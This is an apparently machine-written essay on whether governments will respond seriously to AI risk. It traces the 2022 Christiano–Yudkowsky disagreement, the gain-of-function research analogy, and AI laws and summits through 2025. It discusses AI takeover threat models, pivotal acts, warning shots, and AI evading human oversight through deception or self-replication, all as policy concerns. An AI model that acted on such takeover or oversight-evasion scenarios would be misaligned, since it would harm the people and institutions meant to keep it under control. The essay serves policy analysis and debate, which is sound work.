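# Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether governments will respond seriously to AI risk

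## What each man expected of governments in 2022

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano are two of the best-known researchers on whether advanced AI could kill or displace humanity. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and has written about the danger since the early 2000s. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, and in 2022 he ran another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Christiano replied the same month with "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Most items on both lists are technical, but a few are about politics. In those, the two men disagree about whether governments could restrain dangerous AI by ordinary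 means such as laws, treaties and controls on computer chips. Later events have some bearing on that dispute.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at almost everything. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Yudkowsky sets a much lower bar and would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a condensed version of his list for other readers, reduces this standard to the absence of an existential catastrophe. In an AI takeover, AI systems decide what happens and humans can no longer stop them. Both men take that prospect seriously, and Christiano's first point of agreement with Yudkowsky is that powerful AI has a good chance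 of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

### Yudkowsky: restraint only moves the deadline

In point 4 of his list, Yudkowsky says he thinks the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving the algorithms and publishing them. So each year more people could build a lethal system, and they would need fewer resources to do it. His rule of thumb is that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

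Suppose the leader could build such a system in 2030 and five rivals could do it by 2032. A law that binds only the leader would delay the system by two years. A treaty that binds all six would delay it until a seventh developer could build one, with the help of cheaper chips and better published methods. This is what Yudkowsky means when he writes that restraint by the powerful actors delays the time limit without lifting it. He would count a government policy as more than a postponement only if it completely halted progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth. Even with unlimited time to prepare, he thinks humanity would face a grave threat, because researchers would still have to get alignment right on their first attempt at a dangerous level of capability.

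In points 5 to 7, Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer might build only weak, safe systems, but this would not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one. His recurring example is Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders he describes as openly contemptuous of AGI safety, and which in his telling destroys the world six months later. He concludes that someone has to perform a "pivotal act", a large action done with AGI that prevents anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock illustration is an AGI that builds swarms of microscopic machines to burn every GPU on the planet. He says he does not advocate this and uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power the real act would take.

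In point 7 Yudkowsky says that nobody has found a milder act that would work because none exists. If people could solve the problem with the tools they already have, they would not need to wait for AI. They can't, because other actors of about equal strength don't want to be stopped, and an AI weak enough to be safe would not change that balance. He mocks the idea of having a language model post well-informed arguments on Twitter to improve public debate. He grants that this would be "cool", but says some other laboratory would end the world just as soon.

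Points 4 to 7 never mention governments by name, which is odd given how much of the later argument depended on them. The closest they come to a political forecast is in point 6, where Yudkowsky says that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable opinion is willing to consider, and that he expects them to stay there. His pessimism about states shows in that remark and in his assumption that "every big actor" refraining together is too fragile to rely on.

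### Christiano's agreements

Christiano, the optimist in this exchange, writes in agreement 2 that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon. He thinks a strong consensus about the danger is unlikely until such systems already pose a meaningful yearly risk of extinction or something like it, and that there may be no fire alarm. In agreement 3 he adds that even if everyone came to accept the danger, the response could easily be "totally unproductive". He calls it wishful thinking to look at a story of doom and say that we wouldn't let it happen.

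In agreement 12, Christiano writes that not building powerful AI, the policy Yudkowsky rules out, "appears to be a difficult policy problem" because it needs a kind of cooperation between rival states that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. In agreement 13, he says that in 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and that COVID had since lowered his confidence. In agreement 6, he says that people who think about AI accidents drift toward risks that sound less like science fiction but are much less likely to wipe out humanity, and that this may not change until the fatal risks are already here.

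Together, these points suggest that Christiano expected governments would typically notice the danger late, argue about the wrong risks and fail to cooperate. In 2022, he and Yudkowsky might have chosen similar outcomes as the single most likely one.

### Christiano's objection to the pivotal act

The dispute starts at disagreement 5, where Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He expects many AI systems, controlled by many different people, to reduce the danger gradually. They would speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what an unaligned AI could do, and use up the "free energy" that such an AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. By "free energy" he means unexploited opportunities, such as insecure computers or profitable inventions nobody has made yet. None of these steps has to be decisive, and he thinks the search for a decisive one produces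 unrealistic stories about the future and bad advice for AI laboratories.

A commenter under the post disputed the point about free energy, arguing that people may not trust even a well-aligned AI to guard their nuclear weapons. They may also refuse to release defensive nanomachines that harm wildlife and cross national borders, and laws and norms will rule out many other uses. An AI that has escaped human control isn't bound by these constraints, so it may find plenty of opportunities that aligned systems left unused. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect Christiano's second mechanism, which is the one that matters for governments. A convincing demonstration could change what officials believe, and an AI could provide one while being far too weak to burn the world's GPUs. Under Christiano's agreements 2 and 3, though, the demonstration might come late, and the world might fail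 to make use of it.

Several of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts begin with an AI laboratory gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming hard power over everyone else, and then using it for something modest, such as restricting who may own powerful computers. In Disagreement 6, Christiano argues that this makes no political sense, because a laboratory with that much power could dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He expects them to respond more strongly and effectively than Yudkowsky allows for, and thinks a developer would find it much harder to take over in secret than Yudkowsky supposes. He calls this kind of plan toxic. It also requires building the sort of system that Yudkowsky himself thinks will almost certainly kill everyone.

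Christiano contrasts the takeover route with "more traditional policy influence", which means persuading governments to restrict the computers. He admits that this would be an unusual success by historical standards, but argues that preferring the takeover route requires extreme confidence about the details of the policy situation. He thinks someone who knew far more about government than he does might have grounds for that confidence, but he sees no sign that Yudkowsky does.

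This is in some tension with agreement 3, because Christiano expects governments to bungle the general danger of AI but to react forcefully to a company that tries to seize power. Both can be true, since states have long experience of recognising armed rivals and very little of recognising badly trained AI systems. But Christiano warns at the start of his list of disagreements that he mostly states them without argument, and here he gives no historical cases and doesn't say which agency would do what. His claim is therefore stronger as an objection to Yudkowsky's certainty than as a forecast.

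### A claim about relative odds

Christiano writes that policy's chance of success "still seems much higher than Eliezer's overall probabilities of survival". He gives no figure for either probability. As a hypothetical example, if Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at 1%, and the true chance of governments adopting an adequate restriction on powerful computers were 5%, Christiano would be right even though policy would have a 95% chance of failing.

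A few years of government failure would be little evidence for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, because both men mostly expected failure. Using the same invented numbers, suppose Yudkowsky gives policy success a 1% chance and Christiano gives it 5%. If policy then fails, Yudkowsky had assigned that result 99% and Christiano 95%, a ratio of only about 1.04. If policy succeeds, the ratio is 5 to 1 in Christiano's favour, so only success, or real movement toward it, could give much evidence for one view over the other.

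The chances of survival and policy success are linked, because any world in which people survive thanks to policy is also a world in which people survive. P(survival) must therefore be at least P(policy success) × P(survival given policy success). With survival at 1% and policy success at 5%, the last term can be at most 20%, so a person who held both numbers would have to believe that humanity probably dies even if governments do what the reformers asked. Yudkowsky could believe this, since point 4 is that anything short of a worldwide halt only postpones the end, or he could put the chance of policy success far below 5%. Christiano's one sentence doesn't make clear which of these positions he is disputing. Testing the first requires evidence about whether chips and algorithms would spread despite government action, while testing the second requires evidence about whether politicians will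 act.

### How much time there would be

Much of the disagreement about governments follows from an older one about the speed of AI progress. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps. The first point on his list is that the game-playing program AlphaZero surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, and in points 13 and 14 he argues that many of the worst problems will not show up until a system is already dangerous. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay by another writer who cites Yudkowsky's list, similarly says that AGI with the abilities of a scientist would probably outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". If so, legislators would have no warning to act on, because the last system before the lethal one would seem like a useful product, and the first incident serious enough to prompt a hearing would kill everyone.

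Christiano expects AI's impressive achievements and its harms to come gradually. He thinks AI will get better at improving AI by doing research much as humans do, with no threshold past which it suddenly takes off (disagreement 4). He also expects systems to show their abilities as they develop rather than hide them while waiting for a chance to act, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things and training selects against any system that holds back. Before an AI can design molecular machines, an earlier one will therefore have done something slightly less impressive in public (disagreement 3). Governments can react to each of these earlier systems. Officials can test it, voters can use it, and it may cause a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that shows the danger before a catastrophe. Laws usually take years to pass, and on this view governments will have some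 years to act.

Christiano's account gives governments only some slack, mostly before AI that has a large impact on the world becomes AI that transforms it beyond recognition. In agreement 8 he says that this step will more likely take years than decades, with a real chance that it takes months. In the comments he put about 15% on a "singularity", roughly that transformed world, by 2030, and about 40% by 2040. One commenter, who expected it sooner, described Christiano's median scenario as one in which humans are still in charge in 2035, minor disasters have served as warnings, policymakers know the arguments and there are probably international treaties. If the even-odds date were 2030 instead, the commenter argued, most of these advantages would be lost. Governments would be less competent when the transformation came, useful warning shots would be less likely and strategies that rely on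 policy would work less well. The commenter thought that most of Christiano's other disagreements would survive the change of date, but his hopes for policy depend on the later one.

Yudkowsky commented in that thread. He asked why another reader had kept a similar list of disagreements private, complained that he could not find a plain list of difficulties in a report by Christiano's organisation, and argued over whether an AI trained to imitate human thought would stay safe. In the discussion on the Alignment Forum, where researchers in the field debate such posts, he did not respond to disagreement 5 or 6, and the claim about governments went unanswered.

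### Three questions to put to the record

"Will governments respond seriously?" runs together several things that can come apart, and the two posts disagree about them to different degrees.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have similar views on whether governments will notice the danger in time. In his second point of agreement with Yudkowsky, Christiano expects consensus only once the danger is present, and Yudkowsky would say that this is too late. They disagree about whether weaker systems will provide a usable warning beforehand.

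Agreement 12 and disagreement 6 both concern whether governments will impose binding rules, meaning requirements backed by law and penalties rather than promises a company can drop when a rival pulls ahead. Speeches, summits and voluntary commitments can show that a government has noticed the risk, but they are poor evidence that it will make anyone stop. Christiano thinks success would be historically unusual, but he gives it much higher odds than Yudkowsky gives anything going right at all.

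*Is the action enough to stop dangerous systems everywhere?* A strict law in one country may do nothing about a laboratory in another, and the two men may have been judging government action against different targets. Yudkowsky's target is the worldwide halt described in point 4. When a commenter asked what the plan was, Christiano said that many people hoped to build enough agreement about the risk to delay the deployment of AGI by six months to two years if things looked dangerous, and had given some thought to harder measures that might delay it for longer. He would not call this a plan. Two years is also the time Yudkowsky allows before five more developers catch up with the first, so whether such a delay saves anyone depends on what alignment researchers achieve in that time.

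## The argument from COVID and gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments make a virus or other pathogen more transmissible or more deadly in order to study it. In 2021 and 2022 they became the standard example for people who doubted that governments would restrain AI. COVID had killed millions of people, and a laboratory accident in Wuhan was at least a plausible cause, yet governments neither banned the experiments nor stopped paying for them. Restraining AI would be much harder, so the doubters argued that governments would fail at that too.

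An earlier version of the argument was about the pandemic response itself. According to *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Western countries had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, and most of them did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. One reader replied that most institutions did act within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be plenty for AI that develops over years. Another pointed out that Taiwan, Australia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland mostly did sensible things early, and concluded that failure was not inevitable. A country can protect its own people from a disease, but these successes are less reassuring about AI if, as Yudkowsky thinks, every capable country has to hold back.

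### How a precedent became a test

In a 2021 written debate with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, Yudkowsky cited COVID as a general failure of government. Ngo suggested it showed instead that governments will restrict new technologies "even at colossal expense" to avoid a small risk of large harm. Denmark's suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine over rare blood clots fits this description. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was looking for the one abstract interpretation of a massive failure under which everyone does the right thing next time.

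A reader then asked Ngo whether a world so wary of technology would have gain-of-function research. Ngo conceded that if the opponents of technology were even roughly rational, banning such research would be one of their main priorities. He also didn't present his reading as his main forecast. But he held that strong forces do impede nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering, and that anyone who expects AI to escape them should explain why. He is right that such opposition exists, but it only helps if it targets the dangerous AI systems, and during COVID much of it targeted vaccines.

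In spring 2022, a reader proposed stopping AGI through regulation, commenting on a post in which Yudkowsky all but gave up on human survival. Someone suggested in reply that people who favored regulation "solve a ban on gain-of-function research first" and then move on to the much harder problem. They would gain experience if they succeeded and lose their dangerous optimism sooner if they failed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, posed a similar challenge that spring to people who opposed pivotal acts. He asked why they expected a demonstration of AI's abilities to lead the world's governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI, when those governments had not even banned gain-of-function research. Christiano relied on such demonstrations a few weeks later.

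Some people treated the challenge as a plan of action. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a comment from the same debate, lists reasons to try for a gain-of-function ban first. Campaigners would learn what works, or at least what obstacles they face. A clumsy attempt to regulate AI could turn the industry hostile and give one political party an anti-AI reputation, while a clumsy virus campaign would do less damage. The comment also separates the claim that regulation may be very hard from the claim that planning a pivotal act may still make things worse, which Wentworth's question tends to merge.

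Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the fullest version of the argument that October in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, posted under his username (So8res, 2022). He recalled advising effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good it can, to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. Despite "valiant effort", he wrote, the reformers had achieved approximately nothing. Yet in his telling, the only people pushing for gain-of-function research were half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool and might help, whereas AI has enormous economic forces behind it and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that anyone who expected governments to behave sensibly after a warning shot had to explain why the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

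Readers asked what the valiant effort had been. One noted that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a large spending bill, but nobody in the discussion could name a serious campaign by effective altruists against gain-of-function research. Vaniver, a commenter on Soares's post, thought this was also bad news, since a movement that passes up such an easy target may do no better on AI. That may be so, but it is a criticism of the movement rather than of governments, which can't respond to a campaign that nobody runs.

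### How far one failure should move the odds

The argument is one about probabilities, so it helps to put invented numbers on it. Suppose someone starts at 50-50 on whether governments will restrain dangerous AI, which is close to Christiano's 2019 estimate for humanity's handling of novel, high-stakes challenges. That person then observes that governments have not banned gain-of-function research. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a ratio:

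odds of success = (1 to 1) × P(no ban, if governments will succeed on AI) ÷ P(no ban, if they will fail)

Suppose the odds that governments will succeed on AI start out even. If the lack of a ban on gain-of-function research is twice as likely in worlds where they will fail as in worlds where they will succeed, the odds of success fall to 1 to 2, a chance of one third. If it is ten times as likely, the odds fall to 1 to 10, a chance of about 9%.

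Nearly everyone in the dispute agreed that the chance should fall, but they disagreed about the size of this ratio. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that government is "big and diverse and crazy", and can be competent at a hard task while botching an easier one. He suggested that perhaps a 10% hope of sane government behaviour remained. Vaniver insisted that failing at things that seem easy must be evidence of an inability to do things that seem hard. A commenter called Mau agreed that it was some evidence, but thought it much too weak to support the conclusion that policy probably can't deliver.

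Mau has the stronger argument. No probability can exceed 1, so a ratio of ten requires that at most a tenth of the worlds where governments eventually succeed on AI would have reached 2022 without a gain-of-function ban. But reform is slow even when it eventually succeeds. Another reader pointed out that about fifty years passed between the finding that cigarettes cause cancer and the first smoking bans. Many governments that will eventually act on AI could have gone two years after a pandemic without banning gain-of-function research, so a ratio closer to two than ten seems reasonable.

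### Whether AI is a harder case

The ratio also depends on how alike the two problems are. One optimist argued that gain-of-function research had an unusual protector in the National Institutes of Health, a decades-old agency that funds the work and dislikes listening to outsiders. AI had no such agency in 2022, and officials kept asking what they should do while the experts had no answer or disagreed. The counterargument was that AI would have its own defenders as soon as a restriction looked serious. A small group with a lot at stake usually beats a public that cares only a little, and AI companies have far more money than virologists.

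The same discussion turned to what an AI ban would say. A law against AI that murders people would add little to the laws against murder, because the feared disaster comes from a developer who thinks the program is safe. The optimist replied that if AGI cost more than $1 billion to build, a regulator might need to watch fewer than 20 firms in the Western world, each with a reason to report cheating rivals. Both sides preferred a rule based on computing power to one based on a definition of AGI. They admitted that it would work only while dangerous systems needed a lot of computing power, and Yudkowsky expects that to stop being true.

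Other commenters cited cases where governments had done better. Governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, destroyed most chemical weapons under verification, and phased out CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Kaj Sotala, who also commented on Soares's post, recalled that the futurist Anders Sandberg had studied such bans and found that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them. Industry had good substitutes for CFCs, and chemical weapons had proved to be of little use against a modern army.

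Nuclear weapons are the better precedent, since many states did want them. Mau argued that limiting their spread was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. If so, governments have failed at an easier task and succeeded at a harder one, as Kokotajlo's reply requires. Lawrence Chan, who comments as LawrenceC, answered that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from others and could coerce their allies. Yudkowsky added that few countries could make the materials, and that a bomb doesn't produce gold and then ignite the atmosphere if someone turns it up too far. AI does make money and has obvious military uses, and software is easier to hide than a uranium plant. Another commenter noted that when physicists warned Western governments about atomic weapons, the governments raced to build them.

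A subtler reply to Wentworth was that COVID hurt people but mostly left states stronger, while AI could threaten the states themselves. On this view, governments will react to AI much more strongly than they did to virus research, though perhaps not helpfully. A supporter of the view pointed to the costly American controls on selling AI chips to China, which had no counterpart in biology. The controls do show that the US government took AI seriously, but they were meant to hold back a rival, and a government that takes AI seriously can still hurry to build it first.

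Officials also have to recognise a warning shot before they can respond to it. Fabian Schimpf commented on Soares's post that many governments believed COVID had jumped from animals to people, and so had not seen it as a warning about laboratories. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that this made the outlook for AI worse, because the gap between a possible lab leak and a proven one is much smaller than the gap between an early AI accident and a hostile superintelligence. Oliver Habryka predicted that people would blame an AI accident on one wicked chief executive. The AI incidents of summer 2026 later tested that prediction.

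The alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah hoped warning shots would change what AI laboratories did, and had never expected them to work mainly through governments. The forecaster Eli Lifland tried to estimate the value of warning shots by multiplying the chances that one occurs (75%), that reformers have a good plan ready (50%), that they have the influence to carry it out (35%), and that the plan turns doom into a good future (5%). The product is about 0.66%, which he considered high for a single way of reducing AI risk.

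### The American record on gain-of-function research

The United States had tried restricting gain-of-function research before COVID. In 2014, after a 2011 uproar over bird flu experiments, the government paused new federal funding for some work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in 2017. Critics in the 2022 debate complained that the pause had covered only public money, and that a prominent coronavirus researcher kept his grants once NIH decided his work fell outside the definition. A 2021 Senate bill to make the moratorium permanent stalled.

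COVID did eventually lead to new rules for risky pathogen research. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that the Biden administration widened the range of experiments that need special review but retreated from a broader proposal. The rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but President Trump ordered their replacement the day before.

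Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House), told agencies to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The policy was due within 120 days, and a strategy for research done without federal money was due within 180. In July 2025 NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that even critics of gain-of-function research disliked the list of experiments, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public.

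The replacement was due in early September 2025 and arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, forbids federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it evade vaccines. Borderline projects can go ahead once an independent panel finds that they don't meet the definition. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The vague wording worried people on both sides. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has pressed for stricter controls, said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the possible results "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

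The prohibition covers only federally funded research. Universities that take federal life-science grants must report dangerous work that someone else pays for, but the policy only encourages them to stop it. According to a footnote, ending all such research by American institutions would require a statute, and a working group will explore options for privately funded research. The strategy on that subject had been due more than eight months earlier. The 2022 debate had already included a warning about this gap. When the federal government stopped NIH from funding some stem cell research, California paid for it instead.

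Implementation was also incomplete in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until mid-October to set up the review panel and until mid-November to publish guidance. Research institutions had until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until the agency's own requirements were in place.

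Governments have therefore not passed the test. Soares had asked for global bans, and Wentworth asked about a world that actually bans the research. An American funding rule falls well short of both, and even the looser demand to win "a ban" would seem to require a law that binds private laboratories. Still, Soares's complaint that the government still funds the dangerous work no longer describes American policy, and "approximately nothing" is out of date. Someone who lowered their estimate because there was no ban in 2022 should partly reverse that change.

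The way the change came about supports Schimpf's explanation. In a fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House said that a laboratory accident had likely caused COVID. The administration believed it had seen a warning shot and acted on it without waiting for scientists to agree. But it acted five years after the pandemic began, and Yudkowsky's rule of thumb is that rivals would catch up with the first developer of dangerous AI in two years.

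## First laws and institutions, and the US reversal, 2023 to 2025

Governments acted on AI much faster than they had on virus research. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. By the end of 2023, 28 countries had signed a statement that mentions catastrophic harm from AI, the American president had ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and European negotiators had agreed on the main terms of a law. None of these measures stopped anyone from training a model, and the United States reversed much of what it had done in 2025.

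### Yudkowsky asks for a treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. A week later Yudkowsky wrote in TIME magazine that this was far too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would track every GPU sold, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. He meant that states should enforce a treaty, and he rejected violence by individuals, but many readers took the article as a call for violence.

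In the TIME proposal, Yudkowsky gives states the job he had assigned to a pivotal act in 2022, since a treaty would take away the GPUs that his imagined machines were to burn. The proposal also fits his earlier demand for a complete halt in both hardware and software. He addresses software by lowering the cap on computing power over time.

He did not expect governments to agree. In an interview recorded the day after the article appeared, he said he had thought such a treaty very unlikely and had assumed it had no popular support. Friends then kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to the idea. He still thought everyone was going to die, but it seemed foolish to him not even to say what ought to be done.

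Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected, and that the reception of the TIME article had been a pleasant surprise. According to *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), the article was the most-viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. That December, Bourgon attended a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their probability of one. MIRI would not have predicted that at the start of the year, so by its own account it had been too pessimistic about whether politicians would pay attention.

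The surprise led MIRI to change its plans but made it only slightly more hopeful. Bourgon said MIRI made policy and public communication its top priority because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because its attempts to reach the public had gone moderately well. He thought the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year earlier. Policy work still seemed "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan seemed less likely to. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, expecting more from influencing AI laboratories than from regulation over the next one to three years. MIRI's main goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. If governments would not go that far, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. In May 2024, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications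 Strategy* that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

### Declarations, institutes and a reporting rule

The British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the resulting statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It created no duties, but it did address loss of control, warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of serious, even catastrophic, harm. It also covers bias, privacy and disinformation, and expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. This fits Christiano's expectation that people would drift toward risks that sound less like science fiction, although the declaration still included loss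 of control. The government told the UK Parliament that those attending found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

On the summit's second day, the UK government announced that ten of the countries, the EU and the leading Western AI companies had also agreed to work together on testing new models. China was not part of that agreement. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a British AI Safety Institute the week before, which the member of Parliament Julia Lopez called the world's first. The United States set up its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards. Both institutes studied loss of control as well as misuse. They could ask a company for early access to a model but could not demand it or block a release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute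 early access.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on October 30, had more force. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. Loss of control appears later, in the definition of the models covered, which includes models that could evade human oversight through deception. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the order required companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the steps they took to protect the resulting model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

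By outside estimates, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The general threshold was roughly five times higher, and probably no existing model reached it. Developers had to report their test results, but after doing so they could still release a model that had done badly on every test. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and never finished it.

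At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks. Each would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. On paper this was the strongest commitment of the period because it covered development as well as release, but it was voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds. In a separate statement, which China did not sign, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named the evasion of human oversight and unauthorized self-replication as possible severe risks.

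### What Christiano thought promises could not do

Christiano had helped develop the idea behind the Seoul promises, the responsible scaling policy. In such a policy, a company states which AI capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until those protections improve. METR, which began as the model-testing team at Christiano's research center, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

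In October 2023, Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary policies were not enough. Some companies would never adopt them, those that did would lack adequate oversight, and the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer. He thought a very good policy, properly carried out, might cut the risk tenfold. Even so, he thought it reasonable to complain that a private company imposing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible", and he noted that someone more pessimistic might put the remaining risk above 10%. He wrote that a "sufficiently competent state" would regulate immediately. It might require better security before anyone trained a larger model, or limit how fast training runs could grow, and either rule would often lead to temporary pauses.

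Christiano was closer to Yudkowsky on a full halt than their 2022 exchange suggests. He thought a lasting, enforced, global pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk further, but that it had major drawbacks and was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He was unsure whether a pause in the West alone would help, because developers would catch up faster afterward if chip production continued, and some work would move to countries with laxer rules. Yudkowsky gives much the same reason for thinking partial restraint only postpones the deadline. They differed over what to do in the meantime, since Christiano expected company policies to make regulation easier by giving legislators tested rules to copy. A commenter replied that this was regulatory capture, in which an industry writes the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

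In April 2024 the Commerce Department made Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, to design and run tests of frontier models. He had argued that governments could do useful work on AI risk and was now doing some of it himself, though the institute had no power to stop a company.

### The European law and the California veto

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, and it entered into force that August. Most of it regulates uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after chatbots became popular during the negotiations. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The preamble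 repeats the Bletchley phrase about issues of control. In July 2025, a code of practice written to help companies comply made loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Meta refused to sign the code, but the law still applies to it.

The EU AI Act was the first binding law anywhere to require the makers of frontier models to address loss of control. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

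California came close to enacting a stricter law, Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and the state attorney general could have sued. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several members of Congress opposed the bill, while Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

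Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. He said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

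The point about size is fair, and people in the 2022 debate had already conceded that such rules work only while dangerous systems need a lot of computing power. But it is a weak reason to leave the largest models alone, since new dangerous abilities will usually appear in those first. Regulating AI by where it is used would also do little about the accident that worries Yudkowsky and Christiano, which could begin inside the developer's own data center before the system is in use. The campaign also confirmed the warning that wealthy defenders of AI would appear as soon as a restriction looked serious.

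### The reversal in Washington

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. In *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, the law firm Linklaters interprets the revocation as a sign that the administration wanted lighter regulation. Trump needed no court ruling or vote in Congress because Biden had acted by executive order.

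Three weeks later France hosted the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley, and dropped "safety" from its title. Vice President JD Vance told delegates in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries, including China, signed a voluntary statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained little about loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, Britain partly because it found the text too vague on national security. The summit was also the deadline for the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. Most of the companies published one, but several did not and faced no penalty.

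Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February, though it kept studying loss of control. In June the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had for too long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary testing agreements, and its new mission focused on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI systems. The government still had people who could examine a frontier model. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, included a call for research on how to understand and control AI systems, but its main aim was to win a race with China.

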